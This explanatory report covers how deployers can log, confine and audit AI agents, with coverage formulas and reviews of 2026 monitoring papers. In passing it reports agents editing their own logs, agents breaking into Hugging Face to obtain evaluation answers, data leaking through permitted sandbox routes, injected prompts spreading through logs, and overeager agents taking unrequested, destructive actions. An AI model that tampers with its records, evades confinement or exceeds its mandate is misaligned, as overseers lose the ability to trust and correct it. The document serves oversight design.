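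Logs kept for one purpose also tend to be used for others. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs that help the company's security team investigate its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also uses them to track how staff adopt Codex and which tools they use. Adoption figures may be harmless, but a manager could use the same records to judge how hard individual employees work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which record-keeping for accountability raised surveillance concerns and met resistance from staff.

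Removing identities from the log is an obvious but difficult solution. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using workflows with invented customers. They planted faults, such as an agent returning the wrong customer's records, and gave a repair program different versions of the log.

Ordinary redaction replaced email addresses and similar strings with placeholders. With the redacted record, the program produced correct output in 140 of 210 faulty cases, compared with all 210 with the full record. A matching program could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs, because identifiers remained elsewhere, some of them in encoded form.

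Two other versions did much better. One gave only comparisons, such as whether the records belonged to the requested customer. The other replaced each identity with a pseudonym that stayed the same within a run. Both allowed correct output in all 210 cases, and the matching program identified nobody. But under all 15 versions tested, an attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs. Removing some of the counts from the comparison version stopped this attack without affecting the repairs.

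A second repair program, written independently, fixed all 42 of its cases with pseudonyms but only 39 with comparisons. In two of the three failures, the reduced record lacked the file setting the program needed to locate the fault. If people can use a log to answer only the questions someone expected, it loses the main advantage of recording everything. Pseudonyms preserve more information, but Xu and colleagues designed theirs for the same identity formats that the matching program looked for, so a real company's logs would probably leak more than the test logs did.

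### The log as a target

A complete log would put contract terms, customers' details and any password a tool displayed in one place, so an intruder who reached it would not need to break into the separate systems. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) note in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that agents often share sensitive information through messages and common memory, and a complete log would create another copy of all of it.

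A log can also spread an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how staff posted a malicious prompt on the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The same danger exists wherever an AI system reviews logs, as one does at OpenAI, because text an attacker wrote for the first agent may also influence the reviewer.

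An agent may also be able to alter the record. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the name "compromise recording" for relying on records instead of prevention. It compares the approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will see the damage. Designers of computer systems rarely relied on it, because a clever intruder could undo the damage and alter the record. The problem is still current, since agents tried to change their logs in the Hugging Face incident. A total log therefore needs at least some confinement, to keep the agent away from its own record.

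### The reference monitor

Confinement is meant to make unrecorded actions impossible. Its central idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The main threat was a legitimate user who could write programs and might use them to take over the machine.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user's programs may do. For example, a program might have permission to read a file but not change it. The hardware and software that perform the check must meet three conditions:

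- It must always run. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- Nobody it controls can tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how an existing Honeywell system failed. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but the system suspended this check while the operating system carried out tasks such as input and output on the user's behalf. One could instead treat the whole operating system as the checkpoint, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

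Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the first condition as complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This applies even during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. The system must also identify the source of every request.

Anderson's monitor grants or refuses access. To use it for coverage, a deployer would have the monitor record each action before releasing it, which would add some delay. If the agent can act only through the monitor, every action that reaches the outside world has a record. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a related design for financial agents, in which each action needs its own temporary authorisation, linked to evidence collected after the action.

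The best argument for confinement is that it makes forgotten channels easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes then tend to show up quickly. If a company blocks every channel it hasn't approved and forgets one that the agent needs, the task fails and somebody complains. If the company instead permits every channel it hasn't forbidden, the agent can use a forgotten one without leaving a record.

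Companies already use parts of this approach. OpenAI, for example, doesn't give Codex open-ended internet access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The logs can include user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and records of allowed or blocked connections.

### Where confinement runs out

Confinement gives full coverage only if the agent cannot get around the checkpoint. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore treats every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, including programs started by the agent's code. In the renewal, the script that collected competitors' prices would have to obey the same limits as the agent.

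Ordinary computers often fall short of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but file tools, connections to other software and some automatic scripts still run directly on the user's machine. A company can put the whole program in a container, a sealed environment with its own files and network rules. But the documentation describes a shared container setup as "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because employees can still run Claude Code outside it unless the company controls what they install.

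The checkpoint also cannot record what happens inside external services. Approving a destination means approving whatever the agent can do there. Anthropic reports that data once left a sealed environment through an address that the environment's network rules correctly permitted. A remote tool can also change after a company has approved it.

A company can extend the boundary to services whose access rules it controls. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which cloud systems refuse changes from anyone without credentials from a central broker, so an agent that found a stray password could not use it to change anything. The purchasing company could enforce this rule on its own cloud account but not on the supplier's website.

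The boundary also does not cover agents run by other organisations. Without a contractual right to the credit agency's records, the company would have to leave the subagent's work unrecorded or do without the service.

The position of a checkpoint also affects how much information it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible positions, from beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. Checks closer to the service are harder to bypass but have less information about the task, and can often identify only whose credentials came with the request. The paper recommends combining several layers, though each added layer is more software to verify.

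Anderson's size condition is especially hard to meet if the checkpoint has to judge what an action means. A language model that decides whether a request exceeds the user's instructions cannot be tested completely, and Anthropic's check still missed 17 per cent of such cases. A program that copies the request into a log and forwards it can be small, which favours putting a simple recorder at the exit and leaving any judgement about meaning to a separate system.

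Isolation can also make recording harder. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that confined the company's desktop agent. Administrators could collect event logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A deployer that confines an agent has to build recording into the boundary, because its existing tools may not be able to monitor what happens inside.

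Confinement also makes agents less useful. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. If the approved route is too slow or limited, staff will look for another, as they did when banks banned texting. Similarly, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, although that figure concerns approval prompts rather than confinement. Confinement works only where the company can enforce it and the permitted channels are good enough for the job.

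### How the three approaches fit together

| | Purpose-based rule | Recording everything | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Which records the deployer owes | How much to keep from connected channels | Which channels the agent can use |
| Judgement it needs | What each action was for | None about purpose, but some about privacy and retention | Which channels are worth opening |
| Supplier's web chat in the renewal | The company must record it or keep the agent out | Recorded only if the browser is connected | Blocked until the company can record it |
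| Main weakness | Purposes are hard to identify | Personal data, false alarms and theft | Outside services and lost usefulness |

These approaches address different problems, so a deployer can combine them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that a reference monitor does not determine which approvals or evidence an action requires. A purpose-based rule can specify them. Confinement then makes compliance achievable by keeping the agent off channels where the company could not follow the rule, and broad recording is one way to follow it on the remaining channels.

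For the renewal, the company could run the agent in an environment with only one outside connection, which is recorded, and keep everything that passes through it for a short time. Staff would then judge the purpose of each record, when they know more about the job. They would keep the renewal records for the life of the contract and delete the calendar entry, so the company would have a clear reason for each record it kept longer. This would also address part of the financial industry's complaint about having to keep trivial messages.

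Choosing the length of the short period is difficult. With a thirty-day period, Anthropic's April transcript would have been deleted well before the July search. The period should depend on how long problems usually take to surface, and few companies yet have enough experience with agents to know how long that is.

### When a channel rule is enough

The purpose-based rule adds nothing to coverage when every action an agent can take must pass through one channel and the company records everything on that channel. The company has then recorded every action, whatever its purpose.

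Anderson described a system close to this. He thought a database query service could be secure even on the flawed machines of 1972 if the service checked every reference to the data and users could only submit queries, not write their own programs. The remaining risk was that someone had hidden a way around the checks in the underlying software, so the people who built and maintained it had to be trustworthy.

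A modern equivalent would be an agent that answers customers' questions from a fixed set of documents through one chat window. If it has no shell, browser or subagents, the company can log the document look-ups and the chat at a single gateway and measure coverage by channel. The company would need to consider purpose only when deciding how long to keep each record. If a developer later gives the agent a tool that runs code or contacts another service, the guarantee holds only if the new tool's actions also pass through the gateway.

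## How can anyone tell what an agent's action is for?

A purpose-based rule needs a way to decide which actions fall under the purpose, unless the agent can act only through one recorded channel. This is the hardest part of the proposal. An examiner can ask a broker why they sent a text, but an agent's reasoning trace may omit the real reason for an action.

A deployer could judge what an action is for from four kinds of evidence: the task declared for the agent; what a message or file is about; the action's effect on money, people or systems; and whether the action belonged to a plan for that purpose. The table uses each kind of evidence as a test on events around the contract renewal. "Yes" means the test would count the event as part of the renewal.

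| Event | Declared task | Content | Effect | Place in a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script collects competitors' public prices | Yes | Unclear: the pages don't mention the renewal | No: nothing changes | Yes |
| The agent buys a credit report that a general review of suppliers will also use | Yes, if the agent declared the renewal | Yes: it concerns the supplier | Yes: it costs money | Yes, for both tasks |
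| A malicious web page induces the agent to copy the customer list | Yes: it happens under the renewal's label | No: it concerns customers | Yes: data leaves the company | No |
| Three chat messages mention a broken machine, a reopening date and a manager's holiday, and together show the supplier how urgently the company needs a deal | Yes | Unclear for each message | Not visible in any one message | Only if someone reads them together |
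| The agent tidies a colleague's calendar | Yes, unless the agent changes the label | No | Yes: it changes a system | No |

Broker-dealers use the content test, which suits them because their rule covers messages, and messages have a subject. But many of an agent's actions have almost no content of their own. The effect test doesn't require judging intentions, but it misses the research behind a decision and includes the calendar. Software can easily apply the declared-task test, but the test accepts any action labeled as part of the task. The plan test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of purpose but needs the most information.

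### Declaring a purpose in advance

Privacy researchers faced this problem before it arose for AI agents, because privacy policies often limit the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) attaches purposes to the data itself. An organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, from general to specific. In the paper's example, marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing, and third-party marketing divides into email and post.

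Each item of data, down to a single customer's address, carries a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited purposes, *P*. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. The permitted purposes are therefore

*A*↓ − *P*↕

where *A*↓ is the allowed purposes with their descendants, and *P*↕ is the prohibited purposes with their descendants and ancestors. If a customer allows marketing but prohibits third-party marketing, staff may use the address for direct marketing. They may not use it for "marketing" in general, since that could include the third-party kind.

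The system also has to know the purpose of each request. Byun and Li consider asking the user, registering each application with a purpose, and inferring the purpose from context, such as a shipping clerk using the shipping software during office hours. They choose to ask, so a database query ends with a clause such as "FOR marketing". They acknowledge that relying on the stated purpose alone would require complete trust in the user, so the system also checks whether the user's role permits that purpose, and can limit the permission to certain times of day. This stops a shipping clerk from claiming a marketing purpose, but a marketer could still type "FOR marketing" while looking up a neighbour.

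*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Its software turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that limits which tools the agent may use. The paper presents the certificate as evidence for one decision, not as proof that every later use of the data fits the purpose. For example, an agent could properly open last year's spending for the renewal but then misuse the figures by sending them to the supplier.

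The tree may be more useful for coverage than the access check. A deployer could place contract renewals and supplier reviews under purchasing and write one recording rule for all purchasing. It would then have to keep the credit report whichever of those tasks the report served. A rule set higher in the tree covers more and produces fewer borderline cases.

### Purpose as part of a plan

A declared purpose can be false or too broad. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) instead defines purpose through planning, so that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

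They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states of the world, *s*, and the actions available, *a*. It gives the probability, *t*(*s*, *a*)(*s*′), that an action in one state leads to another. Each purpose *p* has its own reward function, *r*ᵖ(*s*, *a*), which scores how much an action in a given state advances that purpose. A plan, *σ*, picks one action for every state, and its value from state *s* is

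*V*(*s*) = *r*ᵖ(*s*, *σ*(*s*)) + *γ* Σ *t*(*s*, *σ*(*s*))(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Someone planning only for *p* would choose a plan with the highest value in every state.

Tschantz and colleagues add that the plan must not be redundant, so a step does not count as being for the purpose if the planner could drop it and achieve just as much. This is weaker than requiring each step to be necessary. A physician who could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist or a scan does not need the specialist, but consulting one would still be for the diagnosis.

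An auditor works out all the sequences of actions that such plans could produce and compares them with the log. If none match, the person was not planning for *p*, but if one does, they may have been.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives an example in which one action fits two purposes, treatment and profit. A physician takes an X-ray and can send the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. The X-ray alone has a 90 per cent chance of being enough for a diagnosis. If it isn't, the practice's test has an 80 per cent chance of providing one. The example assigns a treatment reward of 12 to a diagnosis and a profit reward of 9 to sending the record, with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9.

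| | Best action for treatment | Best action for profit |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray is clear | Diagnose now: worth 12, or 10.8 if the record goes to the practice first | Send the record: worth 9, against 0 |
| The X-ray is unclear | Send the record: worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.6, against 0 | Send the record: worth 9, against 0 |

If the physician sends the record after a clear X-ray, the auditor can conclude that treatment was not the purpose. A physician who cared only about the patient and one who cared only about money would both send it after an unclear X-ray, so the auditor cannot tell them apart from the log. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a purpose rule, because another purpose can nearly always explain the same behaviour.

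That is a serious limit for an auditor who wants to accuse someone, but it matters less for coverage. A deployer only has to decide whether to keep a record, and can keep one when in doubt. An action would then be covered if it could have been part of a plan for the purpose, so the credit report would count towards the renewal even if the agent got it mainly for the supplier review.

The 2012 paper also tested whether the definition matches ordinary usage. In a survey, 187 people read about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that allowed this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 per cent said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to save the hospital money but the treatment happened to succeed, 71 per cent said the case worker had broken the rule, and 24 per cent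 disagreed. Most people judged by the plan. However, the scenarios included the plan, which may have influenced the answers, and an agent's log will not always include one.

### Applying the plan test to agents

The definition assumes that people choose the best plan available, but agents often don't. An agent that searches the wrong folder for the contract would fail the test, even though it searched only to find the contract.

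*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An action is aligned with the task if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, causes no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task, directly or indirectly. It may be inefficient or unsuccessful as long as it is a genuine attempt. This definition suits agents better, but applying it takes judgement rather than calculation. To decide coverage, it would also have to drop the condition about consequences, because the deployer would want a record of any harmful step taken to finish the task.

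The formal version also needs someone to list the possible states. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician deciding whether to read patients' records. Tracking the last two actions required 1,088 states, tracking three required 16,250, and their formula gives 287,712 for four. Auditing a three-action case took about 4 to 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time. Faster computers would help with a closed system like this one, but nobody can list every state an agent with a web browser might encounter.

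Watching the agent is not enough either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that behaviour can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be able to set up experiments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to new surroundings. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

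A simpler approach is to write the plan down beforehand. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) treats a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks that achieve it when completed successfully. Before allowing an action, the system checks that the person may perform it for that purpose and that the purpose is still achievable. A company could write a workflow for renewals with a quotation, an approval, an order and a filed contract. But agents improvise, for example with a script that collects prices, which no one would have thought to include. The workflow would work better as a list of steps that the record must contain than as a complete list of the steps that belong there.

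### Difficult cases

Preparatory steps are hard to classify when they happen. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) measures how well models can infer an agent's goal from part of its path. The best model's first guess was right 14 per cent of the time after seeing a tenth of the path, and 56 per cent of the time after seeing all of it. A deployer has an easier job because it knows which task it assigned, but the improvement still suggests that the deployer should record early steps and classify them later.

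Many preparatory steps change only what the agent knows. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends the planning account to such steps by modeling a planner that cannot fully observe the state of the world. Looking up competitors' prices can then be part of a plan because the information may improve a later choice.

Mixed purposes are harder for the theory. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. The traveller would have driven if there were only one event, but has time to attend both only by flying, so neither flight would have happened without both events. If that makes each flight serve both purposes, the lecture's organisers should help pay for the flight to New York, which seems wrong. The 2011 paper leaves this unresolved.

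A recording rule can count the credit report in full under both the renewal and the supplier review instead of dividing it between them, provided that nobody adds the two totals. If the renewal took ten actions and the review took six, with one shared, the agent took 15 actions in all, not 16.

Mislabelled tasks are a particular risk when agents delegate. Anthropic points out that a subagent receives its parent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever the parent asks for looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while it is still recognisable as the parent's own choice.

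A label can also contain too little information. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines false alarms from a system that checks agents' actions against what their users permitted. On one benchmark, 15 of 16 false alarms arose because the user had named the recipient only in free text, which the system did not use for its list of approved recipients. In another case, the agent posted to one page of a website the user had named, and the verdict depended on whether permission for the site covered all its pages.

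Harmless steps that matter only in combination are the hardest to catch. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions as one of two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Anthropic's check deals with part of this problem by treating a chain of commands as one action and by examining programs the agent has written before it runs them. Connecting three chat messages sent over several days would be much harder. A deployer that kept only the steps that looked important on their own would keep none of these messages, so it has to keep minor steps too, at least until the job is over.

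### How often automated checks are wrong

The closest available measurements come from software that checks whether an agent's action fits its task, usually to block the action if it doesn't. Ning and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,264 actions. Three people labelled each action, with high agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space, which probably made agreement easier.

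Two older methods were wrong in roughly half the cases they flagged. The best version of Ning and colleagues' method was right in 89.9 per cent of the cases it flagged and caught 76.8 per cent of the off-task actions. Actions caused by malicious instructions were the easiest to catch, because the instructions left explicit clues on the screen. Off-task actions that began inside the agent were harder to detect.

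*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that compares agents' decisions with the user's intent. In a test on 100 logs without attacks, the tool flagged 38 steps. Manual review found that 25 of these steps had departed from the task and the other 13 were false alarms.

| Check | Off-task actions missed | Legitimate actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, best version | 23% | About 7% |
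| *AgentTracer* | Not measured in this test | 3.5% (13 of 369) |
| Anthropic's check for Claude Code | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of "off-task" differ. They also look better than they would in ordinary use. In Ning and colleagues' benchmark, 44 per cent of the actions were off-task. If 1 per cent were off-task and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

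In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, its check had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also tried a version of the check that received the agent's actions but not the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A deployer that wants to judge purpose later therefore has to keep a record of the user's instructions as well as the agent's actions.

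Anthropic's check tests whether the user authorised an action, which is stricter than testing whether the action relates to the user's goal. A rule about permission needs the stricter test, but if a rule about recording used it, the record would leave out unauthorised steps towards an authorised goal. For example, when the purchasing agent accepted a three-year term, it was acting for the renewal, whether or not anyone had authorised the term.

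### Purposes nobody assigned

Even with a perfect test, a rule that covers only what an agent does for its assigned purpose faces a serious objection, because it leaves out whatever the agent does for any other purpose. The renewal rule would require a record of the price look-ups but not of the theft of the customer list. A more accurate plan test would make this worse, because it would exclude the theft more reliably.

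The size of the gap depends on why agents misbehave. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone else's instructions hijack it, or it has a goal of its own. An overeager or mistaken agent is often still trying to finish its task. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were trying to get the answers to an evaluation they had been set, so the plan test would cover the break-in even though nobody had authorised it. The gap is clearest for hijacked agents and agents with their own goals. Anthropic had not seen an agent with its own goals when it described the check.

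Some overeager actions also fall into the gap. An agent might fix a bug as requested and then delete unrelated old files. The task would have succeeded without the deletion, so under Tschantz and colleagues' rule against redundant steps, the deletion was not for the task. *SNARE* (2026) reports that 19.5 per cent of harmless coding tasks led to unauthorised extra actions, with rates from 4.8 to 57.2 per cent depending on the agent and model. The tasks were designed to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

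Stating a task's limits in the prompt seems to reduce unrequested actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats this as a problem for measurement, because an agent can follow the statement without working out the task's limits for itself. This matters less to a deployer, since the statement still reduces unrequested actions and gives a reviewer something to compare the log with, though a hijacked agent may ignore it.

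The obvious repair is to cover anything an agent does with the deployer's authority, credentials or resources. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorisation system must ask whose authority an agent is using, for what task and through which chain of delegation. The repair would decide coverage by whose authority the agent is using, regardless of the task. It would cover the stolen customer list, because the agent used the company's login to reach it, and it would cover the deleted files too. Because it includes resources, it would also cover an agent that used the company's computers for its own project without logging in to anything.

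Even with this repair, the rule would cover publishing the malicious package in Anthropic's security test but not what the package then did on outside systems, unless the rule also extended to whatever an agent's actions cause.

The repaired rule no longer tests purpose. Every action an agent takes uses computing power that the deployer supplies or pays for, so the word "resources" covers everything, including the colleague's calendar. Removing that word would change little, because the calendar also needs a login. Like the financial content test, the repaired rule stops a deployer from excluding an action because it happened in an unlisted shell. But it no longer lets a firm discard what is unrelated to its business, so it brings back the privacy problems and storage costs of recording everything.

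A deployer could try to stay closer to the financial rule by defining the purpose as its business in general, much as the court in *Arete* read "business as such". This would cover an unauthorised purchase, but copying the customer list for a stranger would be hard to describe as the company's business.

It makes more sense to use authority to decide which actions must leave a record, and purpose to decide which job each record belongs to and how long the company keeps it. If the company then mistook an action's purpose, it would misfile the record or delete it too early, but it would still have made the record. People would separately examine actions that used the company's authority but fitted no assigned task.

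That group would include both trivial and serious actions, and two recent grading methods suggest how to sort them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives one score for how far an agent exceeded its "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would believe they had authorised, and another for the consequences of the excess. Anthropic similarly graded flagged coding sessions separately for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Nobody had asked the purchasing agent to tidy the calendar or copy the customer list, so both actions would score high for exceeding the mandate, but only copying the list would also score high for consequences.

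## How could purpose-scoped coverage be written as a specification?

If authority determines which actions must leave a record and purpose determines which job each record belongs to, a specification needs rules for applying both consistently, so that two people with the same evidence reach the same coverage figure. No published standard does this for AI agents, but several proposals from 2026 supply parts of one.

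### Defining the fraction

Let *A* be the set of all actions that an agent and its descendants take with the deployer's authority or resources. An agent's descendants are the programs and subagents it starts or gives work to, those that they start in turn, and so on. For a purpose *p*, such as renewing a contract, *A*ₚ is the set of actions in *A* that could have been part of a plan for *p*. Each kind of action has a list of required fields. Let *r*(*a*) be 1 if the record of action *a* contains every required field, and 0 if a field or the whole record is missing. Purpose-scoped coverage is then

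*C*ₚ = Σ *r*(*a*) / |*A*ₚ|

where the sum runs over the actions in *A*ₚ and |*A*ₚ| is the number of them. The contract renewal took ten actions and the gateway recorded six, so *C*ₚ is 60 per cent if all six records are complete.

Each request from the agent to any system, service or person could count as one action. A batch of similar read-only requests can also count as one action, but its record must list every request. The script that read forty web pages would then be one action instead of forty.

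A deployer should also calculate the fraction over the whole of *A*, because *C*ₚ ignores actions the agent takes for other purposes. Suppose the agent also tidied a colleague's calendar through the gateway, taking 11 actions in total, and the company recorded seven of them, or 64 per cent. If a malicious web page then induced the agent to copy the customer list through the browser, the overall figure would fall to 7 of 12, or 58 per cent, while coverage of the renewal would stay at 60 per cent.

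Neither fraction reflects how much an action matters. A severity-weighted version gives each action a weight, *w*(*a*):

*W*ₚ = Σ *w*(*a*) *r*(*a*) / Σ *w*(*a*)

Suppose an action has a weight of 1 if it only reads information, 3 if it sends a routine message, changes a record or makes a small purchase, and 10 if it commits the company or discloses something confidential. The six recorded actions in the renewal have a total weight of 21, and all ten actions have a total weight of 45, so weighted coverage is 47 per cent. With weights of 1, 2 and 5 it would be 50 per cent, and with 1, 10 and 100 it would be 38 per cent. A company could choose the scale that gives the highest figure, so it should fix the weights before looking at the log and publish the unweighted figure as well. It has to assign weights to kinds of action, since nobody can assess the details of an action that left no record.

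### Auditable Agents

The definition counts a record only if it is complete. *Auditable Agents* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of completeness. Nian and colleagues say in it that an audit should end in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part depends on a different property of the log.

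| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the renewal log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a purchase order but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier order that a control blocked before the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | It never gives the length of a contract, which the company's rules limit |
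| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It does not show which agent asked for the credit report |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff could edit it without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways. Their Action Coverage Rate counts an action as recorded if the log preserves at least one field about it. Record Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log preserves, calculated only over recorded actions.

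Neither the Action Coverage Rate nor Record Fidelity gives the number of complete records. Suppose each of ten actions needs ten fields, and every record omits the same one. The Action Coverage Rate is 100 per cent and Record Fidelity is 90 per cent, but *C*ₚ is zero because no record is complete. Zero is the right value for any question that depends on the missing field.

Nian and colleagues make a similar point in a short proof about structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. One of their examples is a rule that a certain tool requires prior user approval. To check such a rule, an auditor pools the fields from every relevant entry, including those for the approval and the action. If a required field appears in none of them, the policy is undecidable, meaning the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Adding more entries that lack the field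 does not help. If a company requires approval for contracts longer than a year but no entry gives the contract's length, it could log a thousand purchase orders and still be unable to check any of them.

They acknowledge that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "required". The fields a rule needs can vary with the action. For example, if orders above €10,000 need approval, an auditor can clear an order for €200 without knowing who approved it. A specification should therefore list required fields by kind of action, or it will mark harmless records as incomplete.

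### Three experiments

Nian and colleagues support their case with three experiments, all of which use tools they had built themselves.

For the first, they used Agent Audit, a program that examines an agent's source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings across six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

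These findings concern security, and Nian and colleagues treat them only as indirect evidence about audits. They argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. This is partly convincing, but a program can keep an excellent log of an unsafe command. The 617 findings are also better read as warnings than as confirmed flaws. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, it produced 680 raw findings. An automatic check classed 615 of those as likely false alarms, most of which reflected a deliberate design choice in OpenClaw.

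The second experiment is more useful for a specification because it tests whether recording before each action is practical. Aegis is a checkpoint between the model's request for a tool and the software that runs the tool. It extracts the text from the request's arguments, checks it for signs of risk, applies the deployer's policies, and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record.

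Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the checkpoint would add less than 1 per cent to the total time of a 1,000-step run. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The experiment did not test whether an agent could act without passing through Aegis. The records identify the program that made a call but only part of the chain of agents behind it.

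In the third experiment, Nian and colleagues tried to recover information after the log was gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly alters each agent's word choice in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a document, even if the text doesn't name the agents. With four to six agents arranged in a chain, star or tree, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly.

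In a harsher test, which removed all identifying information, the method scored only 22 to 24 per cent on agent-level attribution, against 0 to 4 per cent for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the measure is probably stricter than simple accuracy, since the other methods scored below chance. The method also has to be in place when the agents write, so a company that rents its models may be unable to use it. It can help establish who wrote a text, but it cannot restore a missing action or check a policy. If the supplier handed over its chat transcript, the method might link the acceptance of the three-year term to a particular agent, provided the message was long enough to carry the pattern.

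Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and they do not say what scores would be good enough. The Aegis result shows that recording tool calls adds little overhead, but it provides much less evidence about finding the calls that need recording.

### Scope, trigger and default

A statement such as "we monitor our purchasing agent" cannot be checked because it leaves too much unspecified. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. These must be fixed before anyone looks at the records. The verdict can be that the evidence supports the claim, that it contradicts the claim, or that the claim is undecidable.

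The scope clause should name the agent, all its descendants, and a person responsible for their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build the logging and deployers to configure it for their own use. A specification for one deployment therefore binds the deployer. If the developer's logging cannot supply the required fields, the deployer may have to choose a different product.

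An agent's descendants must inherit its monitoring duty, because otherwise the agent could avoid it by delegating the work. But this inheritance needs a limit. If an agent publishes software that strangers download, the specification can require a record of the publication and a copy of the code, and treat what happens afterwards as a known gap.

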